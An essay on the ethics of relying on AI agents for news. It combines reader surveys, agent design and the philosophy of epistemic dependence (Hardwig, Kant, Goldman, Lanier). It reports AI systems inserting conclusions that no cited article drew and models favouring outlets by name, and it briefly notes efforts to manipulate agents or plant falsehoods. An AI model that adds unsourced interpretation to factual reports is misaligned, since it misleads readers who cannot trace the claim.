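# The Ethics of Letting AI Agents Gather and Judge the News

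## What people hand over when an AI agent follows the news for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, such as searching, reading and reporting, with little further instruction. Some people now use agents to follow the news. A person can give an agent a standing instruction, which it carries out repeatedly, such as to send a briefing on a subject every morning. Assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots send these briefings. Whether a person may rightly leave this work to a machine is an ethical question, and much of it consists of older questions about whom to believe, how much to find out for oneself, and which decisions a human being ought to make.

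To delegate is to give another person or system a task one could do oneself, with discretion over how it is done. The discretion matters most here. In its account of how delegation goes wrong, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts older automated systems, which worked through a fixed set of actions, with AI agents, which interpret vague instructions and so have more say over how they do the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which proper delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability, states the delegator's intent clearly, and defines roles and boundaries. A one-line request for news meets almost none of these conditions.

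"Following the news" lumps together at least five tasks:

- searching, or finding out what anyone has published or announced;
- selecting, or deciding which items the reader sees and which are left out;
- summarising the items that remain;
- judging reliability, or deciding whether a source or a claim deserves belief;
- judging meaning, or deciding what the news amounts to and what to do about it.

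A person can hand over any of these tasks and keep the rest. An office that pays a clippings service hands over the searching and some of the selecting, but its staff still read the articles. Someone else might read the paper every day and ask a chatbot only whether an unfamiliar website is trustworthy. The tasks also differ in how easily the reader can catch a mistake. Readers can check a summary against the article in a minute or two, but to check a selection they have to repeat the search they wanted to avoid.

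### How many people do this

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents worldwide in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. Only 1% call AI their main source. The users are mostly people who already follow the news closely, so most of them still have other news to compare the answers with. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day.

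Chatbot users are more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%). People may trust chatbots because they have used them, or use them because they already trusted them. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The chapter reports that 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so roughly four in ten chatbot news users click through regularly, if they report their habits accurately. They may well overstate them. These users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. Straight Arrow's *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game* misreported the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which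 would mean that almost none of them check the source.

A later survey from the same institute covered 18,921 people in nine countries between August and September 2026. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that those who use AI for news use it for follow-up questions (49%), the latest news (46%), finding a news source (39%), summaries (38%) and, less often, assessing a source (28%). Selecting stories is not listed separately, but it is part of providing "the latest news", and people who ask for that may not notice that they have delegated the selection. In the spring data, the Reuters Institute found that asking chatbots to evaluate sources ranked high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in places where people distrust the news, such as Hungary and Romania. An outside judge of reliability has an obvious appeal where the local press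 is captured.

Nearly all of this is people asking chatbots one question at a time. Fewer people use AI agents. Felix Simon, one of the survey's researchers, reports that 67% of respondents had not used an AI agent for anything in the past week and 14% had used one for a real task (Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

### One request, step by step

A tenant whose lease runs out in the spring might ask an AI agent, "Tell me each morning what matters about my city's housing policy."

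Companies publish little about how their news agents work, but researchers have described the general design. In *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide a research agent's run into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing a report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that commercial and academic systems are converging on much the same loop. An agent that follows the housing news would go through some version of it every morning.

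The agent starts by interpreting the request. To turn eleven words into a list of smaller goals, it has to decide what "housing policy" covers: zoning, rent rules, shelters, property tax, perhaps a national law that limits what the council can do. It also has to decide what "matters", which depends on the reader. A hearing on a rent cap matters to a tenant, and a change in permit fees matters to a builder. If the agent knows nothing about the sender, it falls back on some default. Zhang and colleagues describe the plans of 2025 models as brittle when a question is ambiguous, with errors carrying through to the later stages. Today's models plan better, but they still have to fill in what the request leaves out. The tenant doesn't see what the agent chose and won't think of this as the step where it judges meaning, although it does a good part of that judging here, before it has read a single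 article.

Next the agent writes search queries. "Rent cap council vote" and "housing shortage developers" will bring back different articles about the same meeting. The language of the query matters too. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in six languages with questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. When the questions were in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers traced over 70% of all errors to retrieving the wrong page or no useful page. Given the right page, the chatbots nearly always took the right answer from it, so for a city whose housing reporters write in Hindi, the agent's searches are a bigger concern than its summaries.

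When an agent searches the news, it decides which results to open. *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes a system in which the agent gets ten results for each query, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The agent has to judge from these which pages are worth reading, and the outlet's name is one of the few clues it has.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outlet's name counts. The researchers showed twelve language models pairs of news stories with the same content, labelled each story with a different outlet, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. Several models strongly and consistently favoured particular outlets, which they would not have done if they had judged by content alone. With real articles from a news aggregator, the outlet still explained the models' choices better than the content did,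 and telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed. The models were small and already dated, so the result may not apply to the best current agents, though the larger models in the group had stronger preferences. An outlet's reputation is also decent evidence, and human readers constantly rely on it. But the best reporting on the tenant's council may come from a two-person local site with no reputation for a model to have absorbed.

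The agent also decides what to read and what to discard. The DeepPlanner agent reads a page in segments and decides after each whether to continue, so it may never reach a rent increase in the annex of a council paper. The effects of discarding are described most clearly in *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026), which presents an agent that searches for research papers. It retrieves about a hundred candidates, screens them by their abstracts and reads 25 to 30 in full. Keeping a useless paper wastes one reading and is visible in the record of the run. But if the agent discards a paper that held the answer, the user doesn't get the answer and can't tell whether such a paper existed. Fischer and colleagues therefore set the screener to keep doubtful papers and log a reason for each rejection. They also fixed the number of papers in advance, so the developer, rather than the user or the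 agent, decides how widely the agent reads.

At some point the agent stops. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the whole process to three actions (search, fetch a page, stop) followed by a report:

r = f(q, D)

Here q is the request, D is the pool of pages the agent has gathered, and f is the language model that writes the report r. The model can draw only on D and what it remembers from its training, so careful writing cannot make up for an article the agent never opened.

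Last, the agent ranks what it has and writes the briefing. In September 2025 a journalism professor gave seven AI systems a request similar to the tenant's every morning for a month: list the five most important news events in Québec, in order of importance, with three sentences and a source for each. J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month* describes 111 stories in which the systems had added a conclusion that nobody in the cited articles had drawn. One wrote that an accident north of Québec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The article mentioned no such debate, and the professor knew of none. The systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do this less. Still, the professor had asked the systems to search, select and summarise, and they also interpreted the news, in the same flat tone as the facts. A tenant who reads that a council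 vote "deepens tensions" between landlords and renters cannot tell whether a reporter found those tensions or the agent added them.

Under a standing instruction, the agent repeats all of this every morning. On the ninetieth morning it may still be using its first interpretation of "what matters", though the tenant has long forgotten the wording and may have signed a new lease. And when the agent reports nothing, the tenant can't tell whether the council did nothing or the agent missed something.

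### Editors, search engines, feeds and chatbots

Newspaper readers never see what the editor threw away either. Scholars call this selection gatekeeping, and Yang (2025) recounts in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* that they applied the term first to human editors and later to algorithms. An editor performs all five tasks, including, on the opinion page, judging what the news means. But an editor's choices are public. Every reader gets the same front page, a rival can print what it left out, and outsiders can track its choices over time. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) presents a tool that follows major publishers' top stories each day and measures what they cover and how they frame it. The tenant's briefing has one reader. Outside researchers can send test requests, as Suzgun and colleagues did, but they can only hope that the answers resemble what real users get.

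A search engine's ranking steers people, but the ninth and tenth results are still on the page, and the user opens the articles and decides what to believe. A social media feed selects stories without a request from the user. People often run into news there while doing something else, and the Reuters Institute suggests this is why they keep using social media for news they do not much trust. Use and trust are more closely linked for chatbots. The tenant is more exposed than someone scrolling a feed, because she asked for the briefing and plans to rely on it.

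The chatbot that answers a single question most resembles the news agent, and may run on the same model, but with the chatbot the user picks the question. If the tenant asks whether the council voted on the rent cap yesterday, she knows what an answer should look like and will notice if she does not get one. When she gives the news agent a standing request, she also lets it decide what to ask.

### Which task, to which agent, on what terms

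Whether people should let AI follow the news for them depends on which task they hand over, to which agent, and on what terms.

The choice of agent makes a large difference. Yang compared the news outlets cited by AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in the spring of 2025, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same mix of outlets. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. When users chose the better of two answers, their choice was not significantly related to the quality or political leaning of the cited outlets. Competition to satisfy users is therefore unlikely to improve the sources by itself. The terms of the delegation cover whether the agent keeps a list of discarded items that the tenant can open, whether it shows how it read her request, whether she can change that reading, and whose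 interests it serves when hers conflict with its maker's.

One of three concerns here is epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for beliefs whose evidence one does not have and often could not assess. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher John Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, so everyone already depends on experts and journalists. The tenant did so before she had an agent. When she drops a story because the agent rates it unreliable, she goes further and defers, which means adopting a belief because a source holds it, without weighing the reasons herself. Deferring can be sensible if she has good reason to trust the source. Many people rely on AI for other reasons. In Simon's survey, 64% named speed and ease as a main reason for using it, and 21% said that it gave them more reliable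 information than other sources.

Another concern is autonomy, both epistemic (governing one's own inquiry and beliefs) and personal (directing one's life by aims and values one accepts as one's own). An agent that fills in "what matters" from a default may keep the tenant well informed about things she would not have chosen to follow. Marchal and colleagues also warn of deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. But the tenant decided for herself that housing policy deserves only five minutes of her morning, and an agent that lets her keep to that serves her aims.

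The remaining concern is the right to a human decision, a claim that a human being should make or review certain decisions about a person. It would apply more plainly if the city used software to rank applicants for subsidised flats than it does to the tenant's briefing, which doesn't decide whether she gets one. But if the agent leaves out the notice that applications close on Friday, she loses her chance at a flat even though no official has turned her down.

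## A physics paper with 99 authors and the need to rely on others

In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a short article by 99 physicists. They had fired a beam of high-energy photons into a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to measure how often the collisions produced charmed particles, which decay almost at once. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) reprinted the article's first page and described how the team had done the work, based on what one of its authors, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, told him. The series of experiments behind the article cost perhaps $10 million. The equipment and the accelerator took about 50 person-years of work, and some 50 physicists spent about another 50 person-years collecting data. The team then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting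 events and found 47 that involved charm.

Nobody could have done this alone. Anyone who tried would have finished long after the result stopped mattering, because Bugg expected a rival group to have a better technique within three years. Many of the 99 would not have known where a given number in the article came from. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have built the machinery. The authors were in much the same position with most of their own article as someone who reads about it in a newspaper. Hardwig asked whether any of them could still be said to know that the result was right.

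### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig starts with an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, p, and a layperson, B, who doesn't. B does have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig argues that this gives B a good reason to believe p too. This reason is odd because B's evidence is all about A (that A has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, for instance). Hardwig denies that it is evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A, and a chain of people who cite one another has to end with somebody who investigated p directly.

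B may not have investigated the question, may lack the ability to do so, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig, who had struggled with freshman calculus, was in this position when he believed in relativity. If such beliefs are irrational, he argues, then so are most beliefs held by anyone in a complex society, and people become less rational as their society learns more.

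Hardwig goes further and claims that B sometimes ought not to think for himself. People who relied on their own judgement about everything would end up with crude, untested beliefs. B can put an objection to the expert, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one, so B has to let the expert decide. B can check the expert's standing only by asking other experts, which makes him depend on them too. On Hardwig's view, a heart patient shouldn't read a little about the condition and then diagnose himself. But a layperson may refuse to defer on finding that the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. When the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or admit to choosing on a basis other than reason.

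Scientists are laypeople about most of what their work depends on. Hardwig therefore leaves the reader to choose between two conclusions. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team of 99 knew the result but no single member did.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objects that B does have evidence for p, because a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. That seems right. If a competent mechanic tells me that my carburettor is broken, I should think it more likely that it is. But the objection matters little, since Hardwig says most of his conclusions need only the premise that B's reasons depend on A's.

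In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) describes a more serious gap. If B knows that A knows p, B can trivially know p, since nobody can know something false. The hard case is a team whose members have no sign that their colleagues did their parts badly, but don't know that they did them properly. Kappel thinks Hardwig had this kind of team in mind, and that trust has to fill the gap. The tenant with her daily housing briefing is in this position. She has no sign that her AI agent skipped the annex of the council paper, but no evidence that the agent read it.

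Hardwig's argument only partly applies to her. He claims that a layperson must defer to experts, but finding out how a council voted takes no expertise, and she could read the minutes. His example of a service station attendant who checks the oil and says it is fine is closer to her case. The driver believes the attendant without thinking him an expert, and could also check the dipstick. So she may take the agent's word on the vote, but if she reads the minutes and they differ, she should go with the minutes. She relies on the agent because she could check any one item but doesn't have time to check them all. Hardwig makes the same point about himself, and says that he chooses where to be intellectually independent.

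### Kant and the book that understands for me

Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) is the best-known statement of the opposite ideal, that people should think for themselves. Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from another, and he blames people for it when they lack courage rather than intelligence. It is comfortable, he writes, to have a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who decides on my diet, and I need not think so long as I can pay. People still advise thinking for oneself. *Introduction*, by Matheson and Lougheed, begins with an open letter in which nearly 30 scholars at Princeton, Harvard and Yale urged new students to do so.

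A subscription to a news agent fits Kant's description uncomfortably well. But he and Hardwig disagree less than their examples of doctors suggest. Kant criticises people who could judge for themselves but are too lazy or afraid to, whereas Hardwig defends people who can't. Kant's maxim may also have been narrower than it sounds. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, cites Joseph Shieber's reading, on which Kant's demand to think for oneself concerns philosophy, morals and mathematics, and people may believe what others tell them about matters of fact unless they have reason not to. On this reading, the tenant can learn from her agent that the rent cap passed, but Kant would object if she also adopted its view on whether rent caps are just. Deference on moral questions also raises difficulties of its own.

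I don't think the remaining charge, laziness, settles much. Most people who use AI do so partly because it is quick and easy, which is more or less what Kant complained of. But someone who is lazy about housing policy may be using the time to think hard about something else.

Few philosophers now defend complete self-reliance. In a passage that Matheson and Lougheed quote, Elizabeth Fricker says that a human being who tried to live without taking anyone's word for anything would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Under her 2006 account, a hearer may accept what a speaker says if the hearer recognises that the speaker is sincere, well placed to know, and better placed than the hearer. This requirement to assess the speaker keeps the hearer autonomous, because she still decides whom to believe and about what. Fricker calls a hearer who makes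 no such assessment gullible.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this asks too much. He imagines Ted, who learns a great deal from online sources, knows nothing about their credentials and believes whatever he reads there. If the sources are bad, Ted will form false beliefs. One could prevent that by teaching Ted to screen his sources or by giving him better ones, which may well be easier. Experiments suggest that people barely beat chance at telling whether someone is lying, and schools already protect pupils by choosing accurate textbooks. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that if the aim is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones, there is nothing wrong with Ted's blind trust as such. He adds that it is pointless to blame Ted for failing to investigate good sources, since at best Ted would carry on as before and at worst he would wrongly drop them.

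That last point works only for an observer who already knows the sources are good. Ted doesn't know this, and he would find out by investigating. Ahlstrom-Vij also requires that Ted's sources would still be reliable if circumstances were slightly different. This is a demanding condition for an AI agent, because a company can replace the model behind the tenant's briefing overnight. For her beliefs to be safe in Ahlstrom-Vij's sense, the replacement must be reliable too. But he is right that better sources can do more for people than better screening. Improving an agent used by a million people will probably prevent more false beliefs than a campaign to make those people more suspicious.

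### When an authority's belief replaces one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski claims that deference is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it. Zagzebski (2014) summarises her argument in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. She starts from the point that I have to trust my own mind, because I could only test it by using it. Other people's minds are much like mine, so to be consistent I have to give them some trust too. When I reflect carefully, I find that some of them are more likely than I am to get the truth on certain subjects. If I govern myself well, I will then believe what they believe on those subjects.

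She also says how. According to her preemption thesis, when I learn that an authority believes p, that fact replaces the reasons I already had for or against p and isn't just weighed alongside them. She took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a citizen's own weighing of what to do.

Some invented numbers show why anyone would accept this. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question a specialist is right 90% of the time and I am right 60% of the time, and that we make our mistakes independently. When we disagree, the chance that the specialist is right is

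(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

So I should go with the specialist every time, and I lose no correct answers by setting my own reasons aside. But I do lose information about how confident to be. When we agree, the specialist is 93% likely to be right. If I set my reasons aside, I stay at 90% either way, which is too confident when we disagree and not confident enough when we agree.

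The main objection to preemption is strongest when a person and an authority already share a belief, perhaps even for the same reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that the thesis gives bad results in these cases. Someone who had worked out the right answer would have to stop basing her belief on her own good reasons as soon as she learned that an expert agreed with her. The obvious alternative is to treat the expert's belief as one more piece of evidence, usually a weighty one. The debate continues, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what we would still owe to experts if we gave up preemption.

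For news, at least, the alternative seems better. If the tenant reads in her briefing that the council met on Tuesday, but she walked past the locked chamber that day, she shouldn't set aside what she saw. Matheson and Lougheed quote Thomas Scanlon, who wrote in 1972 that an autonomous person may rely on other people's judgement if he can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. The tenant can meet that standard without redoing the agent's work.

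*Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of the book in which Zagzebski set out her theory, reports that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI agent might count too. Baril doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. If you trust yourself because someone gives you a cupcake for doing so, that gives you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his mind is to yours, and Zagzebski's reason for self-trust (that it relieves inner conflict) looks a bit like the cupcake. The step is weaker still for an AI agent, since it depends on the other party being like me. Zagzebski also thinks I can presume that other people are sincere because I naturally tell the truth myself, and I can't simply extend that presumption to software. But I can believe a thermometer without thinking it is like me. I only need grounds for thinking that I'll do better by believing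 it than by guessing the temperature, and the tenant needs the same kind of grounds for believing her agent.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks where a layperson could find reasons to trust an expert. His novice faces two experts who disagree, and she has no opinion on the subject that she can rely on and no time to become an expert herself. Goldman thinks Hardwig was too quick to call such a person's trust blind. Even without the expert's reasons, she may have her own reasons to think that one expert's case is better than the other's. Goldman lists five places to look for them. He was writing about people, and some of his list works less well for an AI agent.

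**Arguments.** A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but she can watch a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a weak sign of mastery, since skilled debaters can fake mastery this way. With AI agents the sign is almost useless, because they reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. But a novice can check many claims in the news directly. The tenant couldn't follow the physics article's statistics, but she can open the council's minutes if the agent links to them. This kind of evidence is still useful, then, when the agent shows its sources and she sometimes looks at them.

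**Agreement.** It is natural to ask a second chatbot, and Goldman shows when that helps. Let H be the claim that the rent cap passed, and let X(H) mean that source X affirms it. X's report should move the tenant's belief by the ratio

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)

If source Y then agrees, she should multiply this by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)

If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector, and his example is a guru's follower who believes whatever the guru believes. Suppose X affirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the tenant starts at even odds, X's report raises her confidence to 82%. Agreement from a second source that is as accurate as X, but makes its mistakes independently, would raise it to 95%, whereas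 the follower's agreement would leave it at 82%.

Two chatbots may run on the same model or find the same page. Yang found that the outlets they cite overlap far more within one company than between companies. Similar sources don't prove that the models make the same mistakes, but a second opinion from another company's chatbot is probably more useful. The agent's own reading has the same problem. If it finds ten articles on the vote and all ten rewrite one wire report, it has found one source, and a briefing that mentions "multiple outlets" will mislead her.

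A credential such as a degree shows a novice that established experts have examined someone and found them competent. Goldman traces its value to people whose ability somebody has confirmed, and who then train and vouch for others. News agents have no comparable qualification. The nearest equivalent is an accuracy test run by outsiders, which is useful but covers only one version of a system on one set of questions. Unlike a doctor who passed her exams last year, an agent tested last year may now run on a different model. A general test may also include no questions about the tenant's city.

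**Interests.** This kind of evidence carries over best to AI agents, though it concerns the company that runs the agent rather than the agent itself. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies paid for by drug companies. A novice can use a fact like that without knowing any oncology. An AI agent has no research grant to protect, but the company that runs it may sell advertising or have a deal with a publisher, and the tenant can often find that out. She can't easily see whether such an interest shaped this morning's briefing. If all the companies share an interest, such as playing down bad news about AI, comparing them won't reveal it. Goldman has the same worry about a bias that runs through a whole academic field.

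Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can judge it without knowing the subject, because some predictions become easy to check. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A novice can therefore wait to see who keeps being right and conclude that they know something she doesn't.

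A daily briefing is well suited to this. If the tenant reads that her rent can rise by no more than 3%, her landlord's next letter will help to confirm or refute it. But the record she builds this way covers only what the agent included, not the notice it left out. To test for omissions, she has to check the council's own records now and then to see whether the agent passed on what mattered. This takes less work than it sounds, because if the agent misses one important item in ten, checking ten important items at random gives her about a 65% chance of catching at least one omission (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After a change of model, she should probably start again.

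### Trust, reliance and betrayal

These are all reasons to think a source is accurate, but Hardwig came to believe that among people accuracy isn't enough. In a 1991 paper that Kappel discusses, Hardwig defines a trustworthy witness as one who reports truthfully, competently and conscientiously. A scientist often can't check any of these qualities in a colleague from another specialty. Self-interest won't reliably keep the colleague honest either, because cheats are too hard to catch and many collaborations are too brief. So the scientific community, Hardwig writes, has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members".

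It is far from clear that an AI agent has a character in this sense. Many philosophers would say that we can rely on an agent without one but can't trust it. Annette Baier drew this distinction in 1986 with a story about Kant, whose neighbours are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not his goodwill. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, similarly describe one kind of trust as optimism about a person's good nature that disposes us to believe what she says.

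C. Thi Nguyen disagrees. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that one important kind of trust is relying on something while no longer asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope this way, and people trust their online calendars and search engines this way too. Nguyen thinks we can even feel betrayed by such things, as we can by our own memory, because we had made them part of how we think and act. He warns that trusting something this way too quickly is a kind of gullibility.

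Who is right doesn't much affect what the tenant may believe. Kappel treats trust as a disposition to believe a source without first establishing that it is reliable, and the source need not be a person. He argues that such trust can produce knowledge if the believer discriminates between sources and responds to signs that one has gone wrong. The tenant can do that with an AI agent. But Nguyen's account describes her danger better than Baier's does. By the ninetieth morning she has probably stopped asking whether the briefing is any good. Whether we call this trust or reliance, it makes her less likely to notice if the briefing gets worse.

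The distinction matters more for blame. A climber may be furious with a rope that breaks, but it makes sense to blame only the manufacturer, if it skipped a test, or herself, if she never inspected the rope. Likewise, if the tenant's agent drops the notice about subsidised flats because a property company paid for a friendlier briefing, the people who agreed to that and hid it have betrayed her in Baier's full sense. But often nobody will have decided this, and no engineer will be able to say exactly why the agent dropped the notice. The physicists were better off because, although most of the 99 couldn't have explained a given number, somebody on the team had produced it and could answer for it.

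Hardwig's requirement that a chain of citations end with someone who has the evidence helps show how far his argument extends to machines. If the briefing is about the rent cap, the chain should end with a reporter who sat in the council chamber or a clerk who took the minutes. Their honesty matters just as Hardwig thought. The agent only passes information along, so it needs to be reliable but doesn't need a good character. The argument fails when the agent adds its own conclusion, as the AI systems in the Québec experiment did, because a reader who believes that conclusion is relying on a chain that doesn't end with a person who has the evidence.

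The 99 physicists did nothing wrong by putting their names to work they couldn't check, so depending on others can't be a fault in itself. A physicist who ignored signs that a colleague was inventing data would have been at fault. Similarly, the tenant isn't at fault for getting her housing news from an AI agent, but she would be if she had no reason to think it was any good, or if she kept believing it after her landlord's letters had twice proved it wrong.

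## The 1990s dispute over software agents and the personal newspaper

Jaron Lanier argued in his mid-1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* that even an AI agent that never got a fact wrong might be bad for the person who used it. Very few AI agents existed at the time. Lanier was replying to an idea then popular in the computer industry, that software would learn what each person cared about and deliver it as a custom morning newspaper. Nicholas Negroponte and Pattie Maes, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, did much to promote this idea.

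### A newspaper with one reader

Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, thought people needed less information, but better chosen. In a 1994 column for *Wired*, he imagined an agent that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and write a personalised summary. He guessed that on a workday morning most readers would rather pay $10 for ten pages of the *New York Times* than $1 for a hundred.

In *Being Digital* (1995), Negroponte called this paper "The Daily Me". It would mix the headlines with stories about the reader's acquaintances, people she would see the next day and places she was about to visit. But he didn't think anyone would want it all the time. In the passage that Elon University reproduces, he says that on a Sunday afternoon people like to come across things they didn't know interested them. So he proposed a knob that would turn personalisation up or down like the volume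 on a radio, and a slider that would move the political slant of stories from left to right.

MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes NewT, a working system of agents that Maes's group built to filter Usenet discussion groups. Each user had several agents, perhaps one each for politics, business and sport. The user could name keywords, authors or sources, or submit a paragraph and ask for similar articles.

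*Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on a 1994 paper by Maes, lists four ways her agents learned. They watched and imitated the user, took the user's feedback, learned from instructions and examples the user gave them on purpose, and asked other users' agents for advice. The advice helped when an agent met something new. In Maes's *Intelligent Software*, an email agent that receives an unfamiliar kind of message learns from other agents that people usually read personal mail before mail from a mailing list.

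Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, explain how the watching worked in two prototypes, one for email and one for calendars. Whenever the user did something, the agent stored the situation together with the action. It described an email by features such as the sender, the recipients and the words in the subject line. When a new email arrived, the agent looked for the few stored cases that most resembled it (five, say), giving more weight to features that had been good guides to the user's behaviour. It then predicted the action that those cases best supported, and worked out how confident to be:

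confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

N is the number of stored cases the agent consults, and n is how many of them are similar enough to count. Of these n cases, n₁ support the prediction and n₂ oppose it. The distances to the nearest supporting and opposing cases are d₁ and d₂, respectively.

Suppose a news agent worked this way and compared a new article with five past ones, all similar enough to count. The reader opened four and skipped one. If the nearest opened article is at distance 0.2 from the new one and the skipped article is at 0.5, the agent's confidence that she wants the new article is 0.9. If she had instead opened three and skipped two, all at the same distance, its confidence would be 0.33.

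The user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower threshold and acted without asking when it passed the higher one. The user could set higher thresholds for actions that were hard to undo. In tests with simulated users, seven calendar agents came to make mostly correct predictions, and they had low confidence in nearly all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to take longer with real people, who are less consistent.

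The thresholds were part of a plan for earning trust. The agent started with almost no knowledge, so the user saw its early mistakes while it could still do little harm. It could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar occasions when she had done the same thing, and it kept a report of everything it had done by itself. Maes and Kozierok thought it was probably a mistake to give people an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start, because they would have no chance to learn how it made decisions. People now get AI agents this way. The tenant's housing agent chose her news unsupervised on the first morning, so she had no chance to learn where it went wrong from small suggestions first.

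### Lanier's objections

Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He started with practical problems. If people see the world through agents, he wrote, advertising will become the art of controlling agents, through bribery, hacking or any other means that works. In his shorter essay *My Problem with Agents*, "counter-agent agencies" find out how agents work and design material to attract them. Anyone without this knowledge becomes invisible. Negroponte had expected agents to improve the market. In a 1995 column that Elon University quotes, he suggested that agents could tell sellers anonymously what users wanted, so that marketers would no longer have to guess. Lanier's forecast looks better now that people try to plant falsehoods in AI answers. The two-person news site that covers the tenant's council is the kind of source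 he expected to become invisible.

Lanier also thought agents would become a bottleneck. Because programs are more alike than people are, he expected a few designs to narrow what everyone saw. Yang found that models from the same company cite much the same outlets, which fits this prediction. But newspapers that all print the same wire report are a bottleneck too.

Lanier's other main practical complaint was that an agent's model of its user would be a cartoon. Someone interested in Balinese ritual would be filed under travel and then offered a travel game show. This was a fair description of the technology, since programmers chose by hand the features that Maes and Kozierok's prototypes could detect, and the agent couldn't learn an interest that none of them captured. A current language model can easily tell an interest in ritual from an interest in holidays. But he added that the cartoon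 reinforces itself, and better models don't remove that problem, because an agent that learns from what its user reads gets no evidence about the stories it never showed her.

Defenders of agents can answer all this by promising better agents, and Lanier said so himself. His real objection was that people make themselves smaller so that the agent will look clever. He gave five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
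2. The person starts to think of the program as being like a person, much as a child does with a teddy bear.
3. The person starts to think of himself as being like the computer.
4. A computer, unlike a teddy bear, is made of ideas, and the person begins to keep within its categories without noticing what he has lost.
5. An agent makes this much worse, because it contains a model of the person, who unconsciously limits himself to behaviour that fits the model.

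The tenant might have started following housing news because a neighbour was evicted. After a year of briefings sorted into zoning, rents and permits, she may think of housing as those three subjects and no longer wonder what happened to the neighbour.

Lanier offered little evidence. He told readers to watch someone use the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, and see how they contorted themselves to take simple notes. The third step is the weakest. Lanier calls it "unavoidable psychological algebra", but plenty of people talk to their cars without coming to think of themselves as cars. His argument doesn't need this step, however. In *My Problem with Agents* he points out that many people already arrange their lives to look good to the databases that calculate credit ratings. They need only a reason to fit a database's categories, not a belief that it is a person or that they are like it.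 An agent that works best on certain kinds of request gives its users such a reason.

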